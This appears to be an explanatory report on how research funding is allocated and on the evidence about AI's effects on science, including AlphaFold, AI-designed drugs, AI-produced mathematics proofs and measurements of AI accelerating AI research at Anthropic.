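Some funders choose a scientist and let that person choose the projects. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American foundation, supports biologists for five years or more at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. NIH grants usually pay for a specified project over three to five years. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) compared the institute's scientists with NIH-funded scientists who had similar records and prestigious early-career awards.

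The institute's scientists published 39 percent more papers than the comparison predicted, and 96 percent more papers that ranked in the top 1 percent by citations. They also published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work. Both results would be expected if the freedom had led them to take more risks. But the institute may have picked people whose promise did not yet show in their records, and its awards are generous, so the study cannot separate the effect of freedom from that of money or selection.

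The federal government funds some farm research through competitive grants and some through the Hatch Act, which distributes money to state experiment stations by formula. Wallace Huffman and Robert Evenson (2006) used data on 48 states from 1970 to 1999 and found that formula money raised a state's farm productivity more than competitive grants did. They concluded that moving money from the formula to competitions would lower productivity. The White House assumed the opposite in its 2026 proposal to end Hatch funding.

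A station with a guaranteed income can run a breeding programme or soil trial for decades, and its staff spend less time on applications. However, competitive grants more often pay for basic research, whose benefits arrive late and reach farms in every state. A comparison between states misses much of that benefit, so the study is stronger evidence about local farm productivity than about the total value of the two kinds of funding.

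The US government funded research even less formally during the Second World War. Staff scientists at its Office of Scientific Research and Development took problems from the armed forces, looked for the universities and companies best able to solve them, and signed contracts without open competition. This work contributed much to radar and the mass production of penicillin.

Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, traced the inventions that came out of these contracts. Places that received more of the money developed clusters of invention in the same technologies, with more high-technology firms and jobs, and the effect lasted into at least the 1970s. Some of this success may not be due to the contracts, because the office chose places that were already strong and the federal government continued to spend heavily on defence research after the war. The case shows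 that expert staff can allocate large sums well when the goals are clear and urgent. It is a weaker guide to funding open-ended science, where the problems can't be listed in advance.

### The cost of applying

Unsuccessful applications use up time that scientists could have spent on research. Danielle Herbert and colleagues surveyed Australian researchers who had applied for medical research grants in 2012. They estimated that the 3,727 applications took 550 working years to prepare and cost AU$66 million in salaries. About a fifth of the applications won funding, so applicants spent roughly 0.7 working years preparing applications for each award made. Spending more time on an application did not improve its chances.

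Shortening applications may not reduce the time researchers spend on them. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, note that after Australia's medical research council halved the length of its application in 2014, researchers spent more time on it. Their model explains why this can happen.

In the model, each scientist has a project whose value to science is between 0.25 and 1, with low values more common. A stronger proposal takes more work, but good ideas are easier to write about. Scientists recover a third of the effort because writing sharpens their thinking, and the rest is wasted. To win, an applicant has to write a proposal so good that the best of the losers would gain nothing by matching it. As the share of winners falls, the best loser has a more valuable project and would work harder to win, so the winners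 have to work harder too, regardless of how long the form is.

The following figures come from the model's equations, using Gross and Bergstrom's illustrative values and assuming a panel that ranks proposals perfectly. All amounts are averages per award.

| Share of scientists who win | Value of the project | Value lost to writing | Net gain | Net gain if a grant also brings prestige worth 0.25 |
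|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.19 |

Prestige increases the wasted effort because it gives scientists another reason to compete without making the research more valuable. If the prestige is great enough, science would be better off without the programme. Mistakes by the panel reduce the waste, since scientists have less reason to perfect a proposal when luck decides much of the outcome.

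Gross and Bergstrom did not take their values from data, so the table shows only the direction of the effect. The model also leaves out reviewers' time and the chance to send a rejected proposal to another funder. Resubmission would make the writing less wasteful.

### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak applications and the funder draws the winners from the rest. If the panel in the model admits the best 45 percent of scientists to a draw and a third of them win, each has a third of the expected reward and so puts in a third of the effort. The average project is worth 0.66 and the net gain is 0.28 per award, compared with 0.18 if the panel picks the best 15 percent directly. The lottery funds weaker projects on average, but the time it saves more than makes up for this.

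Lotteries also let researchers measure the effect of a grant by experiment. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a partial lottery for some grants since 2013. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues followed 88 researchers from the draw for an average of 3.8 years. The results were inconclusive, which is unsurprising with so few people. Judging by the spread in Li and Agha's data, citations per grant vary so much that a simple comparison of averages would need about 2,700 grants in each group to detect a 15 percent difference reliably.

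The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, began awarding its small grants by lottery among applications that pass a quality check. Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial* reports that applications rose by about 70 percent, from around 600 a round to more than 1,100, and that about 60 percent pass the check. If the number of awards stayed the same, each applicant's chance would have fallen by about 40 percent. To keep the total time spent on applications from rising, applicants would have to spend 40 percent less time on each one. Gross and Bergstrom's model leaves out this effect because it assumes a fixed pool of scientists with ideas.

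In 2024 a German foundation held a lottery before peer review in its Freiraum programme, which supports new ideas in higher education. It received 5,792 eligible outlines of at most 1,500 characters, drew 500 of them and invited full proposals. Reviewers then chose 152 projects. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, estimated that applying, reviewing and administration cost €4.2 million, or 8.4 percent of the €50 million budget, compared with €13.1 million, or 26.3 percent, under ordinary review.

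The comparison relies on applicants' estimates of their hours and of how likely they would have been to write a full proposal without the lottery, and people may overstate both. It also leaves out the value of the good ideas that the draw discarded unread. Ordinary review would be worth its extra cost if the projects it chose were worth at least €8.9 million (18 percent of the budget) more than the lottery's. Only about a quarter of the applicants surveyed expected the lottery to fund better projects than ordinary review, although nearly half preferred the lottery overall.

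Women made up 47 percent of the programme's award winners in 2024, up from 38 percent in 2022. But in 2022 the foundation considered applications in order of arrival, so the change does not show how a lottery compares with ordinary review. None of these programmes has yet produced evidence on whether lotteries lead to better or worse research, and *Assessment lotteries*, a guide from the research coalition CoARA, describes their effects as still largely unknown.

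### Funding and choosing compared

Li and Agha's estimates allow a rough calculation of the gain from ranking strong applications instead of choosing among them by lottery. Suppose the NIH can fund half of the applications in the best fifth. The average percentile of its grants would be about 5 if it chose by score and about 10 if it chose by lottery. Each percentile point corresponds to a difference of about 1.6 percent in citations, so choosing by score would yield about 8 percent more citations. If citations tracked economic value, and every research project in the economy gained as much, α would be 8 percent higher. With β at 3, technology would eventually be less than 3 percent more advanced than under a lottery, and its long-run growth rate would be the same.

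The money itself probably accounts for much more of the gain than selection does. Wartime contracts, Hatch funds and Brazil's Embrapa all produced large benefits without open competitions among individual applicants, although experts still chose the work. One NIH grant adds little to the output of a scientist near the funding line, mainly because that scientist can usually find other money. No study divides the total gain between funding and selection, because nobody has funded a random sample of rejected applications to measure the value of the initial screening. Reviewers agree most about weak proposals, so screening those out is probably the most valuable part of their work.

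The gain from fine ranking may not outweigh the effort of competing. If an Australian grant pays for three people for three years, the 0.7 working years spent writing applications per grant awarded add about 8 percent to the work it funds, about the same as the gain from ranking. A lottery would save only part of that time, since applicants would still have to write something for reviewers to screen.

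## Artificial intelligence in scientific research, 2020 to 2026

In 2018, Cockburn and colleagues described deep learning as a possible general-purpose method of invention, meaning one that people could use across many industries while it kept improving. Engineers could not use hybrid breeding to design an engine, whereas a system that learns to classify and predict could help in any field with enough data. Their count of papers and patents from 1990 to 2015 showed that researchers applied learning methods much more widely after 2009, but it could not show whether this affected discovery. One of their main examples, the start-up Atomwise, used neural networks to predict which molecules would act on a protein, but no drug found this way had reached the market.

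AI can help researchers waste fewer tests by ranking candidates. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 molecules work and a laboratory can afford to test 100. If it picks them at random, it has about a one in ten chance of finding any that work. If AI ranks half of the working molecules in its top 100, the laboratory finds five. But there are still only ten to find, so this is a faster search of an old set, as in the plant-breeding model.

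AI can also produce the idea itself, such as a new molecule, a hypothesis or a proof. This can raise S in the growth equation as well as α, because the system does work that would otherwise need more researchers. Someone still has to find out whether the idea is right. A computer can check a suitably written proof quickly, while a new drug needs years of trials, which explains much of the difference between results in mathematics and medicine.

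### Predicting the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape affects what the protein does in a cell and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but working out one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Scientists have published about 130,000 distinct structures since the 1970s, while databases hold the sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins (Hill and Stein 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*).

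AlphaFold 2, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. It uses statistical patterns among related proteins in many organisms to infer which amino acids lie close together in the folded chain. Every two years, research groups compete to predict shapes that experimenters have found but not yet published. Judges score the predictions out of 100 and treat a score of 90 as equal to an experimental result. The winners' average rarely passed 40 through 2016. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached nearly 90 in 2020. DeepMind put 365,000 predicted structures online for free in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later.

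AlphaFold's predictions do not fully replace experiments. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared them with about 100 experimental structures and found that about 10 percent of the amino acids AlphaFold had placed most confidently were meaningfully out of position. AlphaFold usually gives a protein's default shape, but a drug designer may need the shape it takes when a particular molecule is attached.

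### What happened to laboratory work on structures

Hill and Stein found that experimenters deposited new structures in the public Protein Data Bank at about the same rate after AlphaFold's release as before, even though predictions were now free. More than 60 percent of the deposits in early 2024 used data collected after the release, so experimenters were not simply finishing old projects.

AlphaFold changed how structural biologists work. Most protein structures come from X-ray crystallography, in which researchers usually build their model from the known structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, they used this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often for proteins without a close relative of known structure than for other proteins. By early 2024 the gap was under 10 points, because an AlphaFold prediction could serve as the starting model instead.

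Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, compared papers and researchers that built on AlphaFold 2 with others in structural biology. They matched researchers on their earlier careers and inferred the use of AlphaFold from citations.

| Outcome | AlphaFold users compared with other structural biology |
|---|---|
| Experimental structures submitted | 45 to 49% more |
| Papers per researcher | 2.5% more |
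| Papers per laboratory | 5.1% more |
| Citations per paper | 28.9% more |
| Chance that a patent cites the work | 23 to 34% higher |
| Chance that a clinical article cites a paper | about double |
| Chance that a clinical article cites a researcher's work | no significant difference |

Researchers who used other recent advances in the field, some of which did not involve AI, had similar gains in papers, citations and patents. AlphaFold users stood out mainly for the number and novelty of their structures. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson do not claim that AlphaFold caused the differences, since better-funded laboratories may have adopted it sooner. Their employer, the Innovation Growth Lab, received support from Google DeepMind for the study but kept control of the method. Google DeepMind (2025) has publicised the doubling in clinical citations, but the last row of the table suggests that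 the doubling may not reflect a change in what individual researchers achieve.

A 45 percent gain among users is roughly compatible with a flat total for the whole field. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) found in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* that 20.5 percent of the structures deposited in 2024 came with papers that cited AlphaFold 2. Even if AlphaFold had caused the whole 45 percent gain in that fifth of the work, it would have raised the field's total by only about 7 percent, which is hard to see in data that vary from quarter to quarter.

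### Research on newly predicted proteins

Hill and Stein also studied scientists who use protein structures in other research. Before AlphaFold, only about 8 percent of the proteins in a large, expert-curated database had an experimental structure. Predictions added little for those proteins but provided new information about the rest. Hill and Stein compared research growth in the two groups from 2017 to 2024, excluding papers about structures themselves. The groups followed similar trends before AlphaFold, but afterwards research on proteins without an earlier structure rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to the others. The gap had reached 35 to 40 percent by 2024.

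This comparison cannot distinguish additional research from research that shifted from one group of proteins to the other. Suppose each group had 50 papers a year. If scientists switched five papers from the familiar proteins to the newly predicted ones, the counts would be 45 and 55, a relative rise of 22 percent with no increase in total papers. The link to AlphaFold is also weaker than it first appears. Only about 2 percent of protein papers cited one of its core papers in 2024, although the share was about 50 percent higher for the newly predicted proteins. Either many users did not cite it, or something else contributed to the shift.

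Experimenters also changed which proteins they studied. The share of structure projects devoted to novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but Sun and colleagues found that the decline stopped after AlphaFold 2. By late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the earlier trend. The change came mainly from papers that cited AlphaFold and from proteins with confident predictions, so it is less likely to be a coincidence. It looks like a modest recharge of research opportunities, because scientists took on proteins that had previously been too difficult or risky to study.

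Hill and Stein found no sign that the shift had reached drug research by 2024. Published tests of whether candidate molecules act on particular proteins did not increase for proteins whose shapes were newly predicted, though the estimate is imprecise and companies keep many such tests private. They argue that knowing a protein's shape is not enough to start designing a drug, because biologists must first learn what the protein does and whether it matters in a disease. Speeding up one step also has a limited effect on the whole process. If a drug takes 12 years to develop and finding the protein's shape takes one of them, removing that step saves at most about 8 percent of the time.

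### More papers, fewer topics

Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI research covered a range of topics 4.63 percent narrower than other research did, and the papers that built on it engaged with one another 22 percent less.

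The threefold difference in papers is far too large to be the effect of AI alone. Ambitious scientists in big, well-equipped groups probably adopt new tools first and would have published more anyway. This objection applies less to the narrowing, because that concerns which subjects scientists study. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws scientists towards problems with plenty of data.

AlphaFold had the opposite effect, and a model by Sun and colleagues could explain both. In the model, scientists choose the project with the best expected payoff. A tool that raises the chance of success most where data are already plentiful draws them toward familiar subjects and away from the frontier, while one that helps most where little is known draws them toward unfamiliar subjects. AlphaFold fits the second case because its predictions hold up well for proteins unlike any with a known structure.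 Many other tools need a large set of data from the specific problem a scientist wants to study.

Language models also help with writing. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, used software to detect AI-written text in about 2 million papers posted online between 2018 and mid-2024. After an author's first detected use, their output rose relative to that of similar authors, by about a third in a collection covering mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, and by more than half in biology and the social sciences. Authors in Asia gained most, probably because writing in English had taken them more time. The data end before AI systems could do much of the research itself, so the estimates mostly measure help with writing.

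More papers do not necessarily mean more discovery. Suppose a paper takes ten weeks, seven for research and three for writing, and AI cuts the writing to one week. A scientist who does as much research for each paper as before can publish 25 percent more papers, each worth as much as before. A scientist who splits each project into two thinner papers publishes 122 percent more but does only 11 percent more research, because every paper still needs its week of writing. Someone who counted papers would think the second scientist had gained far more from AI.

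Readers also have more trouble telling good papers from bad. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex language was associated with a better chance of publication in a journal or conference for papers written without AI, but a worse chance for AI-assisted papers. Polished prose used to take effort, so it was a rough sign to editors and reviewers of how much care the authors had taken. As that sign weakens, referees have to judge more papers on their substance, and even before language models arrived, they found only about a third of the errors planted in papers to test them.

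### A disowned study of a materials laboratory

For six months, the strongest evidence that AI speeds up commercial invention seemed to come from a single paper. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described how a large American company had given an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists in randomly ordered waves. The tool proposed new materials with the properties scientists had asked for. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patents and produced 17 percent more product prototypes. The output of the best scientists nearly doubled, while the bottom third gained little.

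The prominent MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised the work, and newspapers reported it widely. In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science raised doubts about it with them, and MIT began an internal review. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the website hosting it. Toner-Rodgers was no longer at the university.

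The paper had appeared to provide what the other studies lack, which is random assignment of AI inside a company's own laboratory, with results followed from the first idea to the product. Without it, the best studies of AI in laboratories compare people who chose to use a tool with people who did not, or proteins with and without a previously known structure, and they mostly count papers. The paper's detailed findings must also be discarded, including the gap between the best and the weakest scientists, which economists had cited as evidence that AI makes expert judgement more valuable. That may still be true, but the paper is not evidence for it.

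Other early claims about materials are hard to convert into a measure of discovery because researchers must still work out which predicted compounds are worth making. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced 2.2 million predicted crystals, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a selection in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

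### Drugs designed with AI

New drugs go through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, Phase 2 gives the first real evidence of whether the drug works, and Phase 3 tests whether it works in many more patients. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted trial results up to the end of 2023 for drugs from companies that specialise in AI.

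| Stage | Completed | Successful | Success rate | Usual rate in the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 24 | 21 | 88% | 40 to 65% |
| Phase 2 | 10 | 4 | 40% | about the same |

If the Phase 1 advantage is real and later stages are unchanged, the same number of candidates would yield between 1.3 and 2.2 times as many approved drugs. AI seems to be good at designing molecules that the body tolerates. It has not clearly become better at picking biological targets, and a wrong target is the most common reason for failure in Phase 2. With only ten trials, the true Phase 2 success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent. Some of the drugs also act on targets that biologists already understood well, and such drugs tend to do better however they are designed.

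Later results are encouraging but concern individual drugs. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published a Phase 2 trial of rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs. AI had helped choose the drug's target and design the molecule. The 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest once-daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial was mainly a test of safety, and each group had fewer than 20 patients, so the gain needs to be confirmed in a larger trial.

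In December 2025 the Japanese company Takeda reported success in two Phase 3 trials of zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. Chemists had found the molecule with the help of physics simulations and machine learning. Whether it counts as an AI-designed drug depends on the definition. Every success rate in the field has the same problem, and companies seeking investors have a reason to use the label generously.

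### Mathematics and computer-checked proofs

During 2026, AI advanced far faster in mathematics than in any laboratory science. In May OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August it published ten more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026). By 21 September a newer model had resolved more than 100 open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. Training of that model began on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

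On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems (Retraction Watch 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, so it made progress on about 9 percent of them. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026), the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems, or about 6 percent of all those tried, and solved special cases of another 27 percent of the 372. One of the manuscripts proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. That question had been open since 1970, when mathematicians settled the version for whole numbers.

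According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this much computing costs $100 to $1,000. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the total including failures was about $1,000 to $11,000 for each of the 372 results. A month of a mathematician's salary would cover that in most rich countries.

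Many of the proofs also come with code in Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that software can verify every step. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, reports that about 45 percent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. According to a passage from the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), 290 theorems have Lean code, but in about 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these manuscripts proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

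OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two depended on it. None of the three had Lean code. Leech and colleagues add that 14 others needed repairs, which is normal in advanced mathematics. A human reader can easily miss a misplaced sign, but a proof checker would catch it because it checks every step.

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence of a gain from AI because its results are so easy to check. A proof is either right or wrong, whereas economists judging AlphaFold had to use papers as a stand-in for discoveries. They also had to estimate how much research would have happened without it. That estimate is easier in mathematics, because other people had posed the problems, often decades earlier, and it is very unlikely that mathematicians would have solved hundreds of them in the same few weeks without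 AI. OpenAI also disclosed roughly how many problems the model tried, which companies rarely do with drug candidates. However, OpenAI chose the list, and the success rate depends on that choice. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier announcement had given a rate of 45 percent.

Being able to check answers by computer also helps to produce the results. Developers can train a model on attempts that a computer has marked right or wrong, and the model can discard faulty arguments before anyone reads them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus therefore wrote, in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), that the system could be a real step towards general intelligence, or only a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where answers can be verified. OpenAI has not published enough about its method to settle the question. Some other work has the same advantage, such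 as writing software that must pass a set of tests, but biology does not, because only a trial can show whether a drug works.

People outside the companies that build the models also benefit. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI system can now have it translate a paper into Lean and check the argument. Until recently this took experts so long that few mathematicians attempted it. Researchers can use these checks to find mistakes in a result before building on it, which is one of the ways peer review was supposed to raise α.

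### Searches that AI has only made faster

An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and its rank measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. Mathematicians do not know whether ranks have an upper limit. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record rose by only one over the next 18 years. Between August and November 2026, searchers using AI raised the record from 29 to 32, according to *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026).

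Three steps in four months is a great increase in speed. But the searchers relied on the technique that Elkies had introduced 20 years earlier, so AI had made the search faster without any recharge, and the question of a limit is still open. A new record is easy to verify, since a computer can confirm that the listed solutions are independent. Checkable work can therefore advance quickly without answering the main question. Many of the October proofs, by contrast, settle the questions they address.

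### From proofs to use

No one has yet put the October results to practical use. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct application when he discussed them that month. One result is a slightly faster method for computing the Fourier transform, which software uses constantly to process sound and images, but the improvement is far too small to matter in practice. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) nevertheless expects some of the ideas to become valuable once mathematicians understand them, and argues that mathematics has always fed into science and technology this way.

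Understanding the proofs may now be the slow step. If a specialist needs two weeks to absorb one manuscript, all 722 would take about 30 working years. Mathematicians could share that work, and AI can help explain the proofs, but they would also have to keep up with later releases. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI's ability to write Lean proofs but warn that a hurried attempt to translate all of mathematics would probably do lasting damage. Lean's shared library already lets mathematicians build on one another's definitions and theorems. Correct proofs that nobody can read or reuse would add to the number of known results without making the next discovery much easier.

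## Artificial intelligence used to improve artificial intelligence

AI research produces models that can themselves do AI research. Companies use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. This work goes into training the next model, which can then do the same jobs better. Hybrid breeding, by contrast, produced better corn, but the corn did not improve the method of breeding. Machine tools are the closest earlier case, since an exact lathe can cut the parts for a more exact one. But the precision of Jesse Ramsden's lathe took about 50 years to reach heavy industry, whereas AI companies release new models every few months.

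The short cycle lets researchers observe several rounds of improvement within two or three years, but it can also make a careful study out of date by the time it appears.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

The most detailed evidence from inside a leading AI company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The data covered test scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and employees' use of AI.

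Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's assessment of Anthropic's progress. METR tracked that progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. It compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

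| Estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

By the main estimate, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in one year, measured at its earlier pace. The estimate falls to 1.4 years' worth when other companies' models are included. METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's data understate its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because other companies tuned their models more closely to the tests.

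The estimate also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Anthropic's earlier estimate, which lacked the newest internal models, was about 1.7. METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration, so their expectations are unlikely to explain why they found one.

The estimate applies to well-specified tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. The index also has no natural unit. A point near the top of the scale may represent more or less progress than a point lower down, so "twice as fast" depends partly on how its makers built the index. Scores on many of the tests have little room left to rise, which could hide some progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that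 matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

METR's best guess is that AI's own help accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that if the 80 percent figure is right, AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. This matches 80 percent of a doubling on a multiplicative scale (2^0.8 is 1.74). But METR also reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

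### Evidence that readers cannot see

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold details that could speed up other AI developers. The missing material includes details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and estimates of algorithmic progress, which is the gain in capability from better techniques rather than more computing power. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement, especially on AI's share of the acceleration.

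METR runs on donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to the Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. However, it uses the companies' models for free, and it acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its access. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

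Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version that METR was allowed to read was less definite. Its central estimate was that AI had multiplied the pace by just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the pace had more than doubled. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

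Anthropic's safety policy uses the factor of two as a threshold. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the cause. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that the company already had. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

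On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The statement is therefore partly a forecast and adds little to METR's measurements. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

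### Designing experiments

Test scores show how good the models are, but not which parts of research AI does well. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) isolated one part, the ability to design experiments and draw conclusions from them. They wrote eight new tasks typical of AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model, and kept the details secret so that no model could train on them.

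In each run, the model under test describes an experiment in words. A separate AI agent, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs the experiment on a single specialised chip and reports the results. The model then plans the next experiment, and this repeats until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, who worked under the same limits with the same coding agent. The experts could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt on each task became the standard.

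The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, used chip time 2.3 times as efficiently as the expert standard. If an expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score, the model would typically need about 17. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results vary greatly between tasks. An average run cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert, including the expert's pay.

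This efficiency has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the final result after the full 40 hours has doubled about every 15 months before and since that date. Both trends can hold if the search has strongly diminishing returns, as in the plant-breeding model, where testing ten times as many lines improves the best one only modestly.

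The models also seem to stay close to known techniques. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 final submissions by originality. Many combined or modified published techniques, but none contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions did not either, so the tasks may leave little room for invention.

Keeping the coding agent fixed separates judgement from programming, so the 2.3-fold figure leaves out any gain from faster or better coding. Splitting the work did not seem to hold the models back, since an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, did about equally well when it wrote the code itself. The tasks also leave out much of what happens at a large AI company, such as training on thousands of chips or coordinating with colleagues. Each task came with a clear, fast score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the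 two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

TasteVal does not test whether a model can choose a problem worth studying. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for human researchers. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals by AI systems with the papers that human researchers went on to write, and reports that the systems were much better at finding promising directions than at turning them into specific approaches. Both tests treat human choices as correct, so a model with good but unusual ideas would score badly.

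### Programmers with and without AI

Programming is a large part of AI research, and the part where researchers have studied AI's effect most. In the first careful trial, run between February and June 2025, METR randomly chose which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI on. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent.

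METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4 percent less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR considers the new data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without it. AI would probably have helped most on those tasks, so the estimates of time saved are likely too low.

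Surveys avoid this problem but are less reliable, since developers' own estimates of their speed can be quite wrong, as METR's first trial showed. In a METR (2026) survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the gain in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

Company records show large increases in the amount of code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled on average, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. But to meet the target, developers may also have split their work into smaller changes, just as scientists can split a project into several smaller papers.

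Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

### The bottleneck calculation

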